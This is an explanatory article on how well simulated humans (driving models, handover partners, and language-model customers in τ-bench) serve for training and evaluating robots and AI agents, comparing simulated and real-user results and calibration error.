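Each regret depends on a single choice, so a tiny difference in similarity can change it greatly. In the handover task, the movement-primitive model's divergence in speed was 0.068, and that of one of the geometric formulas was 0.069. The movement-primitive model was the worst training partner of the six, while the formula was nearly the best, with a regret of 0.07.

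Jiang and colleagues describe some measures as better than choosing a model at random, but their baseline is the average regret of all the measures. The average regret of all the models would be a fairer baseline.

### A realistic score for drivers who crash

The simple neural network had the lowest average divergence of the driving models, 0.03, but its crash rate was 63% and 75% of its cars drove off the road. The three traffic formulas hardly ever crashed and looked more like real traffic on video, but their divergences were between 0.23 and 0.31. Even the models that drove at random, with crash rates above 90%, had lower divergences than the formulas, at 0.05 and 0.06.

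The calculation helps to explain this. It averages over what people do, so leaving out something people do worsens a model's score more than adding something they never do. It also treats each feature separately, so it can miss a car whose speeds and distances are each plausible overall but which drives much too fast whenever it is close to the car in front.

Average divergence identified the best driving partner to train with, but that partner was not a realistic driver, because it crashed most of the time. The mixture network, with a crash rate of 49%, was almost as good, with a regret of 0.01.

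In the handover task, the best partner was also a mixture network. Its average divergence was the second highest of the six, and its hand movements were much jerkier than people's. The movement-primitive model looked more natural but was a bad partner. It follows its planned path wherever the robot's hand goes, but that can't be the whole reason, because the geometric formula with a regret of 0.07 doesn't react to the robot either.

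### Why a less faithful partner can teach more

The robot trained with a particular model of human behaviour is not always the one that performs best when tested with that model. When Jiang and colleagues tested their robot cars among IDM drivers, the robot trained with IDM earned 26.9 points on average, less than each of the five robots trained with the other two formulas and the three neural networks. Similar results occurred with other test models and in the handover task.

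By definition, no policy can beat the true best response to IDM in IDM traffic. The training and test versions of IDM came from different recordings, which may explain part of the difference. The robot trained with IDM probably also failed to find the best response in its 40,000 training steps.

Part of the problem may be that careful drivers give a robot little practice at avoiding collisions, because they almost never brake suddenly or drift out of their lane. The robot may then do badly in the rare emergencies that occur even in careful traffic, or in those that its own mistakes cause. Jiang and colleagues compare practice at avoiding collisions to adversarial training, which makes a system more robust by exposing it to difficult cases.

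Robots trained among the random drivers did poorly, although those drivers crashed the most, so difficulty alone isn't enough. The researchers suggest that a partner's behaviour has to be challenging but still structured enough to learn from. They found less evidence of this pattern in the handover task, where the robot and the giver share a goal and the robot needs the giver to cooperate.

Jiang and colleagues' scoring method may also have favoured erratic partners. Each robot's usefulness score weighted all the test models equally, and five of the eight kinds of driving model crash at least 44% of the time. Practice with dangerous drivers is an advantage in a test that includes so many of them. This can't explain the results in IDM traffic, but it may well have affected which model ranked as the best partner overall.

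No real person took part in the tests, so the study doesn't show which robots would drive or cooperate best with people. It does show that partners that are more like people aren't always more useful for training. It also makes the alternative explanation from 2019 more plausible, since a partner can evidently be useful because of the situations it creates.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes an experiment that did include people. Each language-model assistant was trained by reinforcement learning in conversations with a different simulated user, and another language model scored the conversations. Real people then tried the assistants.

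Some of the simulated users were general-purpose language models instructed to play a user. Giving them personas, or descriptions of who they were, led to better assistants. Assistants did better still when their simulated users had been fine-tuned on what real users wrote, which is a form of behaviour cloning. Human data had also produced better training partners in the 2019 kitchen study.

### Simulated customers and real ones

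A model of human behaviour can be useful for training an assistant because it is harder to work with than people are. A model used for testing, however, should give each assistant the result it would get with people, or at least rank the assistants in the same order.

Most of the recent evidence comes from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. A language model plays a customer with a request, such as returning an order or changing a flight. The agent talks to the customer, looks things up and changes records in a database. It succeeds if the final database is exactly correct and the customer has received the required information.

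Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had people play the customer in 18 of the retail tasks. To choose the tasks, they ran a GPT-4o agent five times on each candidate task with a simulated customer, then took three at each success rate from 0% to 100% in steps of 20. Participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and each did four tasks with the same agent.

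The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with participants in the United States. It averaged 50% with simulated customers because of how the researchers had chosen the tasks. Someone who compared only these averages might conclude that the simulation was accurate to within five percentage points.

But the agent succeeded with people in 30.8% of the tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and in only 39.0% of those where it had succeeded 60% of the time. These errors partly cancel out in the average. To prevent this, Seshadri and colleagues calculated a *calibration error*:

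calibration error = Σ (share of conversations at a difficulty level) × | success with people − success with simulated customers |

It came to 15.1 percentage points.

Some of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably due to chance. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the tasks at 0% were likely easier than they looked. The same argument doesn't explain the gap on the tasks at 60%. The agent averaged about 68% over all the retail tasks, so chance would be more likely to make a task at 60% look too hard than too easy.

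The simulation was also less accurate for some groups than for others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration errors were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. Among participants aged 55 or over, the gap in success was almost 19 points. A single simulated customer can't represent these differences, even if it matches the average.

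Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and judged who was responsible. With simulated customers, they blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures and the customer alone for 40.0%. With people, they blamed the agent for 24.5% and the customer for 62.2%. A developer who used only the simulation might work on the agent's own mistakes and neglect its handling of unclear or incomplete requests.

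### All 165 tasks with people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) repeated all 165 retail and airline tasks with 451 people. Three separate groups covered the full set. An agent based on GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose language models as the customer, in up to 77.8% of conversations.

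People made the agent's work harder than simulated customers did. They wrote short messages in 29.0% of their turns, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o as the customer, and were polite in 15.3%, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4o. Simulated customers also tended to give all the necessary details at once, so the agent seldom had to ask for them.

Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulated customers with people on conversational style and on how they gave information, asked for clarification and reacted when things went wrong. They combined these four scores with the calibration error and a comparison of satisfaction ratings into an overall index from 0 to 100. The table shows some of the results. Calibration error is a fraction here, so 0.10 means ten percentage points.

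| Customer | Similarity of style | Calibration error | Overall index |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B, fine-tuned to imitate users | 30.8 | 0.140 | 62.0 |

GPT-4o came closest to people on how often the agent succeeded, although its style was among the least like theirs. GPT-5.1's style was more like people's, but its calibration error was almost twice GPT-4o's. As in the driving and handover tasks, a model that is more like people doesn't necessarily give more accurate results.

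Making a simulated customer more human in some respects can make it less accurate. On 50 of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a persona based on what they had learned about real customers. Its conversations became more like people's in some ways, but its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29 and its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

A simulated customer could also match the official success rate exactly and still poorly indicate whether people got what they wanted, because that rate comes from an automatic check, and its result often differs from people's own judgments. Of the conversations the check counted as failures, people judged 70.6% successful. Of those it counted as successes, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful.

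Another difference is that real customers can give up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the simulated customer in τ-bench is told to end the conversation only when it has achieved its goal. An agent that tires people with questions may therefore do better in this test than it would in a real shop. The participants in both human studies were also playing a role, so they may have been more patient than customers with their own money at stake.

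A simulated user can produce similar results to a real one even when it talks quite differently. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), a robot agent asks a user which object to fetch. The agent completed 29 of 50 tasks with a simulated user, whose answers averaged 30.2 words, and 27 with a real user, whose answers averaged 4.3. The few extra failures with the real user mostly occurred when the answer didn't distinguish the right object from similar ones. With only 50 tasks, though, the test could easily have missed a true difference of 15 percentage points.

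### Right level or right order

The two τ-bench studies show that testing an agent with simulated customers can give the wrong success rate. Each study compared people and simulated customers on only one agent, so neither shows whether tests with simulated customers would rank several agents incorrectly. Developers often care more about the ranking, because they want to know which version of an agent to release.

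Suppose agent A succeeds with 64% of real customers and agent B with 60%. If both score 14 points higher with simulated customers, their success rates are wrong but their order is right. However, if B often fails to ask for an order number and the simulated customers always volunteer one, B might gain 20 points instead and overtake A. The similarity scores can show that simulated customers volunteer too much, but not which agents benefit.

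*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) therefore argues for checking directly whether simulated conversations can be used to compare agents reliably, as well as whether simulated users behave like real ones. Zhou and colleagues recommend a similar check that doesn't require repeating every test with people. Developers would compare agents on many tasks with simulated users, have people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and report whether the agents rank in the same order.

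Such a check can confirm only fairly large differences. If two agents each succeed about 60% of the time and people try each agent once on all 165 tasks, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 percentage points. Comparing the agents task by task would reduce this margin somewhat, but using fewer tasks would increase it. The check usually couldn't distinguish agents A and B, which are four points apart.
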